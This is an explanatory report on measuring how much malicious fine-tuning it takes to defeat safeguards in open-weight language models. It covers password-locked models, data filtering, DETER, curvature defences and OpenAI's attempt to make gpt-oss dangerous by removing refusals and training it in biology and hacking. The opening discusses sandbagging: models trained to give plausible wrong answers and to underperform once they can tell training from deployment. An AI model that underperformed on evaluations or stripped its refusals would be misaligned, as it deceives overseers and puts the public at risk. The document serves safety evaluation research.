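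*Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) examines what testers can do when the model is more capable than they are. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations*, one team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers up to 90% of the time, and another tried to recover its ability with help only from weaker models. Combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning worked reliably. A summary from MATS, a research training programme, adds that the model must be unable to tell training from deployment. Otherwise, it may perform well during training and underperform again afterwards.

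### From artificial locks to real models

An attack that unlocks these models easily may do worse on abilities that are hidden in other ways. Most of the locks came from briefly fine-tuning a model that already had the ability, and such changes can be shallow. On two of the four tasks, Greenblatt and colleagues slightly improved a locked model by training it further on the weak model's answers, even though those answers should have taught it nothing. The hidden ability was also unusually prominent, because they had directly trained the models to show it whenever the password appeared.

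To check how much the lock's shallowness mattered, the researchers trained tiny models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these took two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by later fine-tuning. The total amount of data was still small, but the models had only 18 million parameters, so the multiple could be quite different in a large model.

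How an ability was hidden may matter more than its subject in determining whether an attack transfers. Le and colleagues found that a steering direction derived from school science questions also recovered hazardous biology when the same kind of lock hid both. But a direction derived from models told to underperform recovered about 0% of the hidden ability in models locked by fine-tuning. Success on one kind of lock is therefore weak evidence about another. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that a model underperforming for its own reasons might resist attacks that work on password-locked models.

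An attack's failure on this kind of check is more informative than its success. A developer could lock a harmless skill in a copy of its own model, then attack the copy with the same budget and data quality it plans to use in the dangerous field. If the attack recovered only 40% of the skill, the developer would have good reason to strengthen the attack before trusting a low score on weapons or hacking. If it recovered 100%, the attack would have met a minimum standard, but it might still fail on a model that had unlearned the material.

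Tests on locked models also measure only how well an attack recovers existing ability. Suppose a model scores 70% with its password, and an attack brings it to 70% without the password. The recovery score is 100%, yet someone with better data might train the same model to 85%. Greenblatt and colleagues say their models may not indicate the harm that tools or further training could add. A model that never learned the dangerous material has no hidden ability to recover, so a tester would need to measure how well the attack teaches that material.

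## Measuring how much an attacker must spend

Developers can try to keep a model from learning about a dangerous subject by leaving it out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dual-use biology from a dataset and trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on it from scratch. They then fine-tuned the models on such text to measure how well they learned it. The aim of filtering is to make an attacker do a lot of training to teach the model the subject, since nobody expects the model to stay ignorant however long someone trains it.

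### Filtering the training data

The full filter works in two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on hazardous biology. It keeps any document with fewer than two of these terms, and these documents make up about 92% of the main training set. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, then selects which of the rest to remove. Because the word search leaves so little for the classifier to process, filtering added less than 1% to the computing power needed to train a model.

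The word list alone caught 98% of the hazardous-biology papers in a test set, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were about something else. For the "strong filter" model, the team discarded everything the list flagged. For the "weak filter" model, they discarded everything flagged in the first 500 billion tokens of training data, but used the classifier to keep flagged documents it judged harmless in the final 50 billion, which contained more scientific text. They also trained an unfiltered model and applied circuit-breaking to both filtered and unfiltered models.

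Ordinary WMDP biology scores can overstate a model's knowledge, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had all answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version that never shows the model the options side by side and instead checks which answer it rates most probable. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

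| Model before any attack | Multiple choice, 868 questions | Options not shown together | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered the score on the harder test to about the level of guessing, with almost no loss of general ability. But the unfiltered model had little of the relevant knowledge to begin with. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 65% on the same multiple-choice questions, so these experiments provide little evidence about a model that starts out much more capable. Filtering's effectiveness may also depend on how developers do it, as Casper and colleagues cite a test in which it was ineffective for gpt-oss.

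### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

For the main attack, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 24,453 papers that WMDP's designers had collected on hazardous biology. Two passes through the papers came to 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps. They attacked each model four times, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA, and plotted its average accuracy as the attack went on.

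*Deep Ignorance*, a summary from EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that led the work, reports that every model's score rose, but the filtered models still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens. The circuit-broken model returned to the unfiltered model's level after only a little fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on encyclopaedia articles also restored the circuit-broken model's score, but it did not raise the filtered models' scores.

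The reported strength of 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens is accurate, but it describes an average of four runs, and an attacker would keep the best one. The unfiltered model also improved during the attack, so a filtered model could stay below it throughout and still reach the level of knowledge the unfiltered model started with. O'Brien and colleagues call their results a lower bound on the worst case and think other attacks would probably do better.

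In a later study of defences that slow training, Rosati and colleagues fine-tuned the strong-filter model, which started at 40.8% on WMDP biology. At one learning rate, it had reached only 47.6% when the run ended after 510 steps. At three times that rate, it reached 61.8% after about 126 steps. The unfiltered model had scored 52.8% on the full set of questions before any attack.

O'Brien and colleagues used a learning rate between those two, so the rate alone is unlikely to explain why their attack had so much less effect in 10,000 steps. The training data may partly explain it, because training on exam-style questions can raise an exam score much faster than training on scientific papers.

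### Reading a cost from a curve

EleutherAI calls a model tamper-resistant if its score stays below the baseline after the attack. This is a pass-or-fail test at a single budget. Plotting harm against budget lets a reader choose the level of harm that matters and look up the budget an attacker needs to reach it.

If *W*(*b*) is the true worst case for budget *b*, the true cost of reaching harm level *h* is

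*C*(*h*) = the smallest *b* for which *W*(*b*) ≥ *h*.

On a graph, this means drawing a horizontal line at height *h* and reading off the budget where the curve first meets it. The first crossing counts even if the curve later falls, because an attacker can stop there. If testers have curves for several attacks, they should use the one that reaches *h* at the lowest budget.

The tested curve can't lie above the true one at any budget on the same measure, so the true curve reaches the harmful level *h* at the same budget or a smaller one. The tested cost is therefore an upper bound on the true cost. If a developer reached the harmful level for $100, an attacker would need at most $100 and might need less.

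Rosati and colleagues showed how large the error can be by trying up to five learning rates on each defence and counting the steps needed to pass 60% on WMDP biology.

| Defence | Steps at the lowest learning rate tried | Steps at the best learning rate tried |
|---|---|---|
| ELM | 120 | 20 |
| RMU | not reached in 510 | 23 |
| RepNoise | not reached in 510 | 30 |
| TAR | not reached in 510 | 66 |
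| Strong filter | not reached in 510 | 126 |

A tester who tried only the lowest rate would have reported that four of the five defences withstood 510 steps. The filtered model's figure isn't directly comparable because the other defences protect a more knowledgeable Llama model, which had to recover an ability rather than learn it.

The main result in *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) is how much fine-tuning an attack requires. They used ordinary medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1 billion parameters on data with most medical text removed. Their method, DETER, adds a step after every 50 normal training steps that raises the model's prediction error on some of the removed medical documents. They then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and recorded how many tokens it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on unfiltered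 data. For each model, they used the learning rate and schedule that required the fewest tokens.

| Defence (1-billion-parameter models) | Increase in error on medical questions before the attack | Tokens needed to match the unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering whole documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering individual medical terms | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning with RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
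| Filtering documents, with DETER | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The RMU model showed the least medical knowledge before the attack, but the DETER model took almost 14 times as many tokens to catch up. The result of a pass-or-fail test would depend on its token limit. All four defences would pass at 50,000 tokens, only DETER at 1 million, and none at 5 million.

DETER's advantage over document filtering grew with model size, from 3 times as many tokens at 113 million parameters to 20 times at 1 billion. Glarou and Jaggi warn that this trend may not continue in larger models or hold for hazardous subjects. They also trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

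Document filtering resisted attack for only 0.10 million tokens in this study, about 3,000 times fewer than in O'Brien and colleagues' attack. The models and filters differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what the two teams measured. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas exam questions require particular facts. A token count is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the harm level and the test used to measure that harm.

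### Steps, tokens and dollars

Casper and colleagues list the choice of unit (tokens, steps, compute or effort) among the unsolved problems of tampering tests. Steps are the easiest to count, but the number of examples in each step varies between studies. O'Brien and colleagues used 10,000 steps, while Qi and colleagues' longest attack on TAR used 1,000. But O'Brien and colleagues processed 16 examples per step and Qi and colleagues up to 64, so O'Brien and colleagues may have processed only 2.5 times as many examples in total (160,000 compared with 64,000).

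Training examples range from a one-line question to several pages of a paper. Counting tokens accounts for this difference in length but ignores the size of the model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters, so it allows comparisons between models of different sizes. None of these units reflects the quality of the data or the skill of the attacker.

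Money can cover everything an attacker has to buy:

total cost = set-up + data + (number of trials × GPU-hours per trial × price per GPU-hour).

O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, the chips that run this training, or 34 GPU-hours in total. The full 10,000 steps would cost about $100, or one cent per step, if the 34 GPU-hours are for a single run, renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, and the attacker already has the data, the software and good settings.

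Casper and colleagues are therefore about right on price when they object that thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. At this speed, 3,000 steps would cost about $30 but take five hours, so finishing in minutes would require more GPUs, a smaller model or shorter examples. The figures in *Token Buncher* (2025), which concerns attacks that remove refusals, imply even cheaper attacks, at about 1.8 GPU-hours each.

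Searching for good settings costs more than running the attack once. Forty trials of the full attack would cost about $4,000, and the same attack on a model ten times larger would cost roughly ten times as much. Only the first successful attacker has to pay this.

The cost of training a comparable model from scratch is a natural upper limit for the budget axis. Tamirisa and colleagues exclude attackers who would spend a significant fraction of that amount, since they could train their own model without safeguards. One of O'Brien and colleagues' models took about 15,600 GPU-hours to train, or $47,000 at the same assumed price. Their longest attack, at 10,000 steps, cost about 0.2% of that, so it covers only the low end of the budget range.

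Prices also show how much an improvement in resistance adds to an attacker's costs. Overcoming DETER took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as overcoming filtering alone. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attack, which was on a model almost seven times larger, that many tokens would still cost less than a dollar.

Expert effort is much harder to measure. A count of training steps leaves out, for example, the work Qi and colleagues did to diagnose TAR's unstable training. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and knowledge to run thousands. Most of the effort comes before the first step, so a defence that only lengthens training adds little to what the attacker must do.

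### Whether data is the real obstacle

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 10,000 steps is not a large amount of training, but they think good training data may be much harder to get than computing power. WMDP's designers reported spending over $200,000 on its datasets and tests. From this, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble suitable data. If the data cost $20,000, the $4,000 of computing for forty trials would be only a sixth of the combined cost.

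The $200,000 is only a rough guide to an attacker's costs. It covers chemistry and cybersecurity as well as biology, and it includes writing exam questions that an attacker wouldn't need. The biology training set consists of published papers, so the main cost was probably choosing them rather than obtaining them. But WMDP leaves out the most dangerous knowledge, and data on that could require rarer expertise and be harder for an attacker to check.

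The encyclopaedia experiment is the best evidence that an attacker's access to data matters. An attacker with no biology text could restore the circuit-broken model's knowledge but made no progress with the filtered models. Filtering may therefore be a real barrier for people with little access to hazardous material, and EleutherAI says it hopes the filtered models' resistance will be enough against such "data-scarce actors".

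The barrier may not last for better-resourced attackers. An attacker who has assembled a good dataset can reuse it on every later model or share it. Attackers may also be able to generate data with a more capable closed model, as in the experiment that trained open models on the outputs of Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems.

Casper and colleagues, who include both of *Deep Ignorance*'s lead authors, say it is unclear how much of an obstacle data is. O'Brien and colleagues likewise say that nobody understands well how the effort put into a hazardous dataset relates to the damage that fine-tuning on it can do. Researchers could investigate this with a second kind of curve, holding the number of steps fixed and varying the amount and quality of the data. They could use a harmless subject, as Glarou and Jaggi did with medicine.

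### Information supplied in the prompt

An attacker may not need to fine-tune the model if they can supply the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of hazardous-biology papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing without the abstracts, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the prompt included the relevant one. A curve that counts only fine-tuning leaves out this kind of attack.

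Circuit-breaking helped here, since models with that defence answered badly even when the abstract contained the answer. But when the team combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, every defence failed. Testers would need to measure harm for each combination of fine-tuning budget and supplied information, not just for each fine-tuning budget.

How much this adds to the marginal risk is less clear. Someone who can find the right abstract can also read it, and these questions were designed to be trivial once the abstract was available. A real project would mean searching for sources, judging them and combining what they say. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search more effectively than non-experts in their own field, so a model without background knowledge may also search less effectively. As far as they know, nobody has tested this in large models.

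Filtering also seems to work only for harms that depend on precise knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues attacked two smaller models from another team, one trained on data with toxic and harmful text removed. The filtered model was only slightly harder than the other to fine-tune to comply with harmful requests. They suspect that a model can learn a tendency, such as being abusive, without the specific facts that a filter can remove.

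### What can be proved about the cost

A measured cost is only an upper bound, so a developer would like a proof that no attacker can succeed for less. Rosati and colleagues approach this through curvature, which describes how quickly the slope of the model's prediction error changes as its weights change. Where curvature is high, a large training step overshoots and increases the error, so the attacker must use a low learning rate and take more steps.

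Suppose a model has two weights, *x* and *y*, and its error is ½(*Lx*² + *my*²), with *L* much larger than *m*. An attacker needs to reduce *y* to a tenth of its starting value using ordinary gradient descent with a fixed learning rate *η*. Each step multiplies *x* by (1 − *ηL*) and *y* by (1 − *ηm*). The attacker must keep *η* to at most 2/*L* to stop *x* from growing, so *y* keeps at least a fraction 1 − 2*m*/*L* of its value at each step. The attacker therefore needs at least 114 steps if *L* is 100 times *m*, and more than 11,500 if *L* is 10,000 times *m*.

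This minimum applies only to that training method. An attacker who first rescales *y* so that both directions have the same curvature can finish in one step. The general results that Rosati and colleagues cite for larger problems give a number of steps guaranteed to be enough, not a minimum, so training may finish sooner.

Their defence raises curvature by changing some of a network's layers. Each layer contains a matrix of weights that stretches its input by different amounts in different directions. The defence greatly increases the largest stretches in a few layers, then adds layers that cancel the effect, so the model's outputs stay almost the same. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, a strong enough version of the defence made training break down at all five learning rates tested.

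The team proved that an attacker can undo this by enlarging the network. Suppose the largest stretch in any of a network's *n* layers is *M*. By adding at most (*k* − 1)*n* layers, the attacker can spread each layer's stretching over *k* layers, each stretching by at most *M*^(1/*k*). Successive stretches multiply, so the network still computes the same function. For example, a stretch of 10,000 becomes four stretches of 10. If the defender increases the stretch to 100 million, the attacker needs eight, so making the defence 10,000 times stronger only doubles the size of the attacker's network.

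The proof is sound for the layered networks it describes, because any matrix can be factored in this way, and in experiments the attack restored fast learning once the team had added enough layers. But the proof sets a maximum on how much the defence can make an attacker spend, and a developer needs to know the minimum. Nobody seems to have proved a useful minimum for filtered models either. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues give an example of a model that contains no information about a subject but learns it in one step, so removing information alone cannot guarantee a useful minimum.

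## OpenAI's attempt to make its own model as dangerous as possible

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at the company had trained copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and computer hacking. They call this malicious fine-tuning. Studies of tamper resistance usually measure how much training it takes to break a safeguard. Wallace and colleagues instead assumed that an attacker would break OpenAI's safeguards, and tried to find out how dangerous the model would then be.

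OpenAI's researchers concluded that their most dangerous versions of gpt-oss were on the whole less capable than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its threshold for high risk. They say this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

### The assumed attacker and the danger threshold

The imagined attacker has strong skills and equipment for reinforcement learning, can collect training data in the dangerous field, and has a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can train gpt-oss much further but can't build an equally good model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, OpenAI used the training software it uses for its own reasoning models, which few outsiders could match.

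The line between modifying such a model and building one is not entirely clear. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million GPU-hours. At $3 an hour, that would cost about $6.3 million, also a seven-figure sum. An attacker at the top of the assumed budget range could therefore pay for the GPU time, but would probably lack the expertise, the data and the money for failed attempts.

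Wallace and colleagues don't report what their attacks cost, and OpenAI lists cost estimates as future work. So readers can't tell how much of the assumed budget the team used, or how quickly danger rises with spending.

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities, a model reaches the High risk level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The framework also covers AI systems that speed up AI research. The team left this area out of the malicious training because gpt-oss was far from High and a little more training seemed unlikely to change that.

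### Removing refusals and training for biology

The team first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and with some changes to the training settings, the model kept its general ability. The released model had scored 0% on a test that requires long answers about biological threats because it always refused, so the score didn't measure what it knew.

For biology, the team used reinforcement learning to teach the model to search the web while it reasoned. The training data combined public and in-house biology questions with material from OpenAI's earlier work on web research. Early experiments showed that the model trailed human experts most at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so the team also built a set of procedures with deliberate errors.

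The table compares the fine-tuned model with o3 and with three open-weight rivals: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

| Internal test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-on knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 1 point higher | Similar to Kimi K2 |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
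| Long answers about biological threats | 20% | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |

The fine-tuned model stayed below the expert baseline on both error-finding tests despite the extra data, but exceeded it on the long answers. The model card ranks o3 first on the hands-on knowledge test too, but the paper's experiments used a near-final version of gpt-oss, so the two sets of figures aren't exactly comparable.

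SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, collaborated with OpenAI on four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. The claim that gpt-oss remained below o3 therefore depends partly on the choice of tests. SecureBio also did a broader assessment, which included hands-on probing by its staff. OpenAI reports that SecureBio found the fine-tuned model's answers less reliable and less thorough than o3's.

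Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the web browser. Removing refusals costs far less than seven figures, and anyone running a model can connect it to a search tool, so a much weaker attacker than the one OpenAI imagined could probably get a large part of the gain.

### Training for hacking

The hacking tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to find a hidden piece of text. The team trained the model on 264 of these and gave it a command line, standard security tools and a web browser. The team blocked websites that contained solutions and kept a set of professional-level challenges for the final test.

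The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the model card's results, it scored 3 points below o3.

The team also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, called cyber ranges, where an attacker has to chain several steps together. Every model scored 0% without hints. The paper implies that models had some success with hints, but the model card says that no model solved any scenario even then.

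When every model scores 0%, it is impossible to tell whether the training helped. A model that scores 0% could also still succeed occasionally. The model card describes 30 trials, and a model with a 1 in 20 chance of completing a scenario would fail all 30 about 21% of the time. An attacker who can keep trying would still find that model useful.

Wallace and colleagues suggest several reasons why the hacking training achieved so little. The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Even after training, the model didn't try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up helpful information only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses at long tasks, such as managing time badly, making mistakes with tools, and giving up too early on promising approaches. The model had extensive training in such tasks before the experiment, so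 the team wasn't surprised that a little more made no clear difference.

The training data could also be the reason. The set had only 264 exercises, and none involved finding unknown flaws in real software. If the data held the model back, an attacker with better data could do better. The team could have looked into this by training on a quarter, half and all of the exercises. If the score kept rising with the amount of data, that would suggest more data would help.

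The team also fine-tuned the model on successful attempts by a precursor of o3, and had the model propose several next steps and pick the best. Neither method added more than four percentage points.

### An extrapolation to 367 attempts

OpenAI's hacking score counts a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A real attacker can try more often, so Wallace and colleagues asked how many attempts the model would need to solve 75% of the professional set. They estimated 367 per challenge.

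Suppose a model has a 7% chance of solving any challenge on one try. If each attempt were independent, 12 attempts would solve 58% of the challenges and 20 would solve 77%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model tends to fail at the same challenges again and again. The team allowed for this with the formula

share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, with *n* = *k*^*α*,

where *p* is the success rate of a single attempt, *k* is the number of attempts, and *α* is lower when repeated attempts resemble each other more. With invented values of 7% for *p* and 0.5 for *α*, reaching 75% takes about 365 attempts, close to the team's estimate. If *α* were 0.6, about 140 would be enough. If it were 0.4, the model would need about 1,600.

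Small errors in the fitted curve therefore change the estimate a lot, and the team had to extend the curve far beyond its data. If they fitted it to the 16 attempts per challenge that the model card describes, 367 attempts is about 23 times as many as the data covers. The paper calls the estimate naive. The exact figure is unreliable, but the estimate supports the general conclusion that the model would need far more than a dozen attempts.

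Whether needing hundreds of attempts would stop an attacker depends on the target. Wallace and colleagues think well-resourced attackers could make that many attempts when searching open-source code on their own machines for flaws. Someone breaking into a live system, however, would risk detection with every failed attempt.

### How close the tests came to the worst case

The paper's results are lower bounds, although its title describes a worst-case estimate. OpenAI acknowledges this for the hacking results, saying that better tools or elicitation methods could raise the scores substantially. The team's simulated attacker was highly skilled at reinforcement learning, but a real attacker might do better in other respects.

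The training dataset was small and covered the skills unevenly, with many cryptography exercises but no previously unknown flaws in real software. The model also worked with simple tools, either a browser or a command line. Other researchers have had better results with software that tracks progress and divides a task among several AI agents. The team used neither this nor more specialised hacking software.

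The team also didn't train the model on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data, although it says that doing so might improve the model further. It compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model whose ordinary biology training data hadn't been reduced as gpt-oss's had, and found no clear difference in biology scores. This suggests that restoring the ordinary data would help little, but the comparison didn't test the effect of restoring the hazardous documents.

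The biology attack also relied on reinforcement learning alone. In a similar experiment by Jang and colleagues, reinforcement learning failed to recover a hidden biology ability that brief supervised fine-tuning on good examples did recover. There is no sign that gpt-oss had a hidden ability, but an attacker can use both methods, and OpenAI reports using supervised fine-tuning only for hacking.

OpenAI asked outside experts to review the method before the release. METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI models, made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table lists eight as implemented. The review led to improvements, including more training data on faulty laboratory procedures and clearer reporting of which failures were refusals.

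The review was limited, though. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. Under a nondisclosure agreement, METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. METR says this didn't change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and a confidential draft.

METR's main unresolved concern was that OpenAI has not published clear criteria for deciding when a model reaches the High threshold. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or its reasons for them. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss was below High, but outsiders can't check how far below.

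The comparison with o3 is inconclusive because o3 was itself close to the High threshold in biology, so a model slightly weaker than o3 could be only slightly below it. According to METR, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except the one on errors in published procedures. That remaining test was a major factor in the decision, and OpenAI had to build its own training data for the skill it measures.

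Outsiders can attack the released weights, and a better result on the same tests would show that OpenAI's estimate was too low. But they don't have OpenAI's fine-tuned models or in-house training data, and OpenAI hasn't published the questions in its hands-on knowledge test. This makes the work much harder to check than TAR, whose designers released the models and code that others used to find its failures.

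### Marginal and absolute risk

OpenAI also considered marginal risk, which is how much the release would add to the harm that existing models and tools make possible. Absolute risk is the harm the model itself makes possible, judged against a fixed standard such as the High threshold. A new release can have low marginal risk but high absolute risk if an equally dangerous model is already public.

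Wallace and colleagues gave marginal risk more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a company can do little about an open-weight model after releasing it. They found that on most biology tests at least one open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level, and concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. The ICLR 2026 version of their paper describes the net new harm as "limited".

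Write *W*(new) for the true worst case of the new model and *W*(old) for the true worst case of the best existing one, with the same attack budget. The marginal risk in capability is then

*W*(new) − *W*(old).

Tests give only a lower bound on each model's true score, so the measured gap between them can be too high or too low. Suppose the new model scores 60 and its best rival 57, a gap of 3 points. If better attacks could add 5 points to the new model's score and 12 to the rival's, the true scores would be 65 and 69, and the release would add nothing on this measure. If they could add 12 to the new model's score and only 2 to the rival's, the true gap would be 13 points.

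OpenAI's comparison probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, because the team fine-tuned gpt-oss but not the other open models, which it mostly tested without a browser. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the rivals, and they expect most differences in the set-up to have favoured gpt-oss. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* suggests that the underestimate could be large, because modification substantially increased dangerous capabilities in the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families.

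There are two reasons to be cautious about this. First, the team used special prompts and repeated attempts to get around the rivals' refusals, which already gave it some of what fine-tuning would. Second, even the original gpt-oss clearly beat the rivals on the test with unpublished procedures. Models are less likely to have seen the answers to that test than to one based on public procedures, so it may be the best evidence that gpt-oss did add something.

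Test scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run and modify. The larger gpt-oss model fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, so someone with little equipment may get more use from it than from a slightly more capable model that needs many GPUs. Wallace and colleagues list ease of use and fine-tuning among the factors their comparison does not account for.

A model's marginal risk can change while the model stays the same. According to the model card, OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, which the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally beat in SecureBio's tests. OpenAI added Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking to the comparison after they came out partway through the work. Both were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss, and OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks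 earlier, the same gpt-oss scores would have implied a higher marginal risk.

If every developer considers only marginal risk, a series of acceptable releases can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose that the most capable open model scores 50 on a test, that 70 marks serious danger, and that developers accept any release that adds no more than 3 points. The seventh release could reach 71 without any release breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn about this gradual progress and say developers should consider absolute risk as well. Their own judgement of absolute risk depended on the High threshold, which only OpenAI can see in full.

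### How the estimate goes out of date

The weights of gpt-oss-120b will stay as they were in August 2025, but attackers will get better at using them. OpenAI's estimate of absolute risk will therefore become less reliable over time, and it will mostly be too low. Attacks that worked in 2025 will still work later, and new tools and data can make more attacks possible.

The hacking results seem especially likely to become outdated. The model often failed because it managed long tasks badly, and better software for running AI agents can compensate for some of this by keeping notes, enforcing time limits or restarting a failed approach. Companies want such software for ordinary office and programming work, so it can be developed without anyone intending harm. Falling prices have a similar effect. If running the model cost 90% less, the budget for 37 attempts at each challenge would cover 370,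 slightly more than the number OpenAI thought would raise the success rate to 75%.

Training data can also improve. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* reported in January 2026 that even the outputs of safeguarded frontier models can strengthen an open model.

The marginal risk from gpt-oss has probably fallen, because other developers have since released more capable open models. By 2026, British and American government agencies were testing Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack. According to TechInformed, GLM-5.2 got an average of 11 steps into the attack, while Kimi K3 averaged 17. The agencies considered GLM-5.2 the most capable open-weight model for hacking as of June 2026. They concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended business networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it initial access.

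These results aren't directly comparable with the 0% scores on OpenAI's ranges. The agencies used a different simulation and counted partial progress, and the later steps were harder than the early ones. But a developer in late 2026 would learn very little from OpenAI's 2025 scores about what an open model could do in a simulated network. OpenAI's comparison with o3 is also out of date, since o3 is no longer close to the best closed models.

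A higher-scoring model such as Kimi K3 doesn't entirely replace an older, smaller one. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on 27 July 2026, and Forkast reports that the download is about 1.56 terabytes. That is roughly 24 times the size of gpt-oss-120b. An attacker who can't afford the hardware for Kimi K3 might still use gpt-oss.

Developers can't withdraw a model's weights after releasing them, but they can repeat the risk estimate. Testing gpt-oss every year with the latest agent software and training data would show how fast its absolute risk was rising. The results could help OpenAI and others decide how large a safety margin to leave for the next model. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

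### Which other developers have published such a test

Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported fine-tuning it adversarially before release. Their October 2025 survey covered ten language-model families, including those of Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. They also found no mention of tampering tests in the documentation for six image and video generators, including Stable Diffusion and FLUX. They point out that a developer may have run such tests without reporting them.

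Two prominent open-weight releases from late 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo, seem to have no published test of this kind. FAR.AI studied Kimi K3.1 Pro by prompting the unmodified model, so its study doesn't estimate what malicious training could add. Amazon (2026) introduced Ergo on 1 December with results from coding and other professional tasks. It presents users' ability to customise the model with their own data as an advantage of open weights, but attackers can customise it too. As of early December, Ergo had been out for only a few days, so Amazon could still publish a more detailed safety study.

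Both models are built for long, multi-step tasks, which gpt-oss often failed in OpenAI's hacking tests. On DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, Amazon reports 77.9% for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 74.2% for Ergo, compared with 71.2% for OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra. High programming scores don't prove that a model is dangerous, but they weaken one reason Wallace and colleagues gave for gpt-oss's low hacking scores. A developer therefore can't assume that malicious fine-tuning of these newer models would achieve as little as it did with gpt-oss.

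## Deciding how strong an attacker to assume

The same model can pass or fail a tampering test depending on how strong an attacker the testers assume. In TamperBench, the Booster defence protected one model well against a weak fine-tuning attack but failed against a full-strength one. OpenAI tested gpt-oss against an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget. A developer that assumed a much smaller budget could have reported a lower risk for the same model.

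### Describing the attacker before the test

In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) proposes that developers write a description of the attacker before they design any tests. The proposal, which began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, covers hacking and weapons of mass destruction. It divides six attributes of an attacker into 29 tiers.

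| Attribute | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | Prompts a model through existing services | Runs a copy of the model | Builds tools and workflows around it | Changes its weights | Achieves what experts thought impossible |
| Knowledge of the field | None | Knows the concepts, can follow protocols | Some expertise, can plan an approach | Works and solves problems independently | Intuitive mastery |
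| Organisation | 1–4 people | About 4–12, informal leader | 12–30, defined roles | 30–100, central command | 100 or more, lasting institution |
| Infrastructure | Public resources | Access to restricted resources | Own purpose-built facilities | Large-scale facilities | – |
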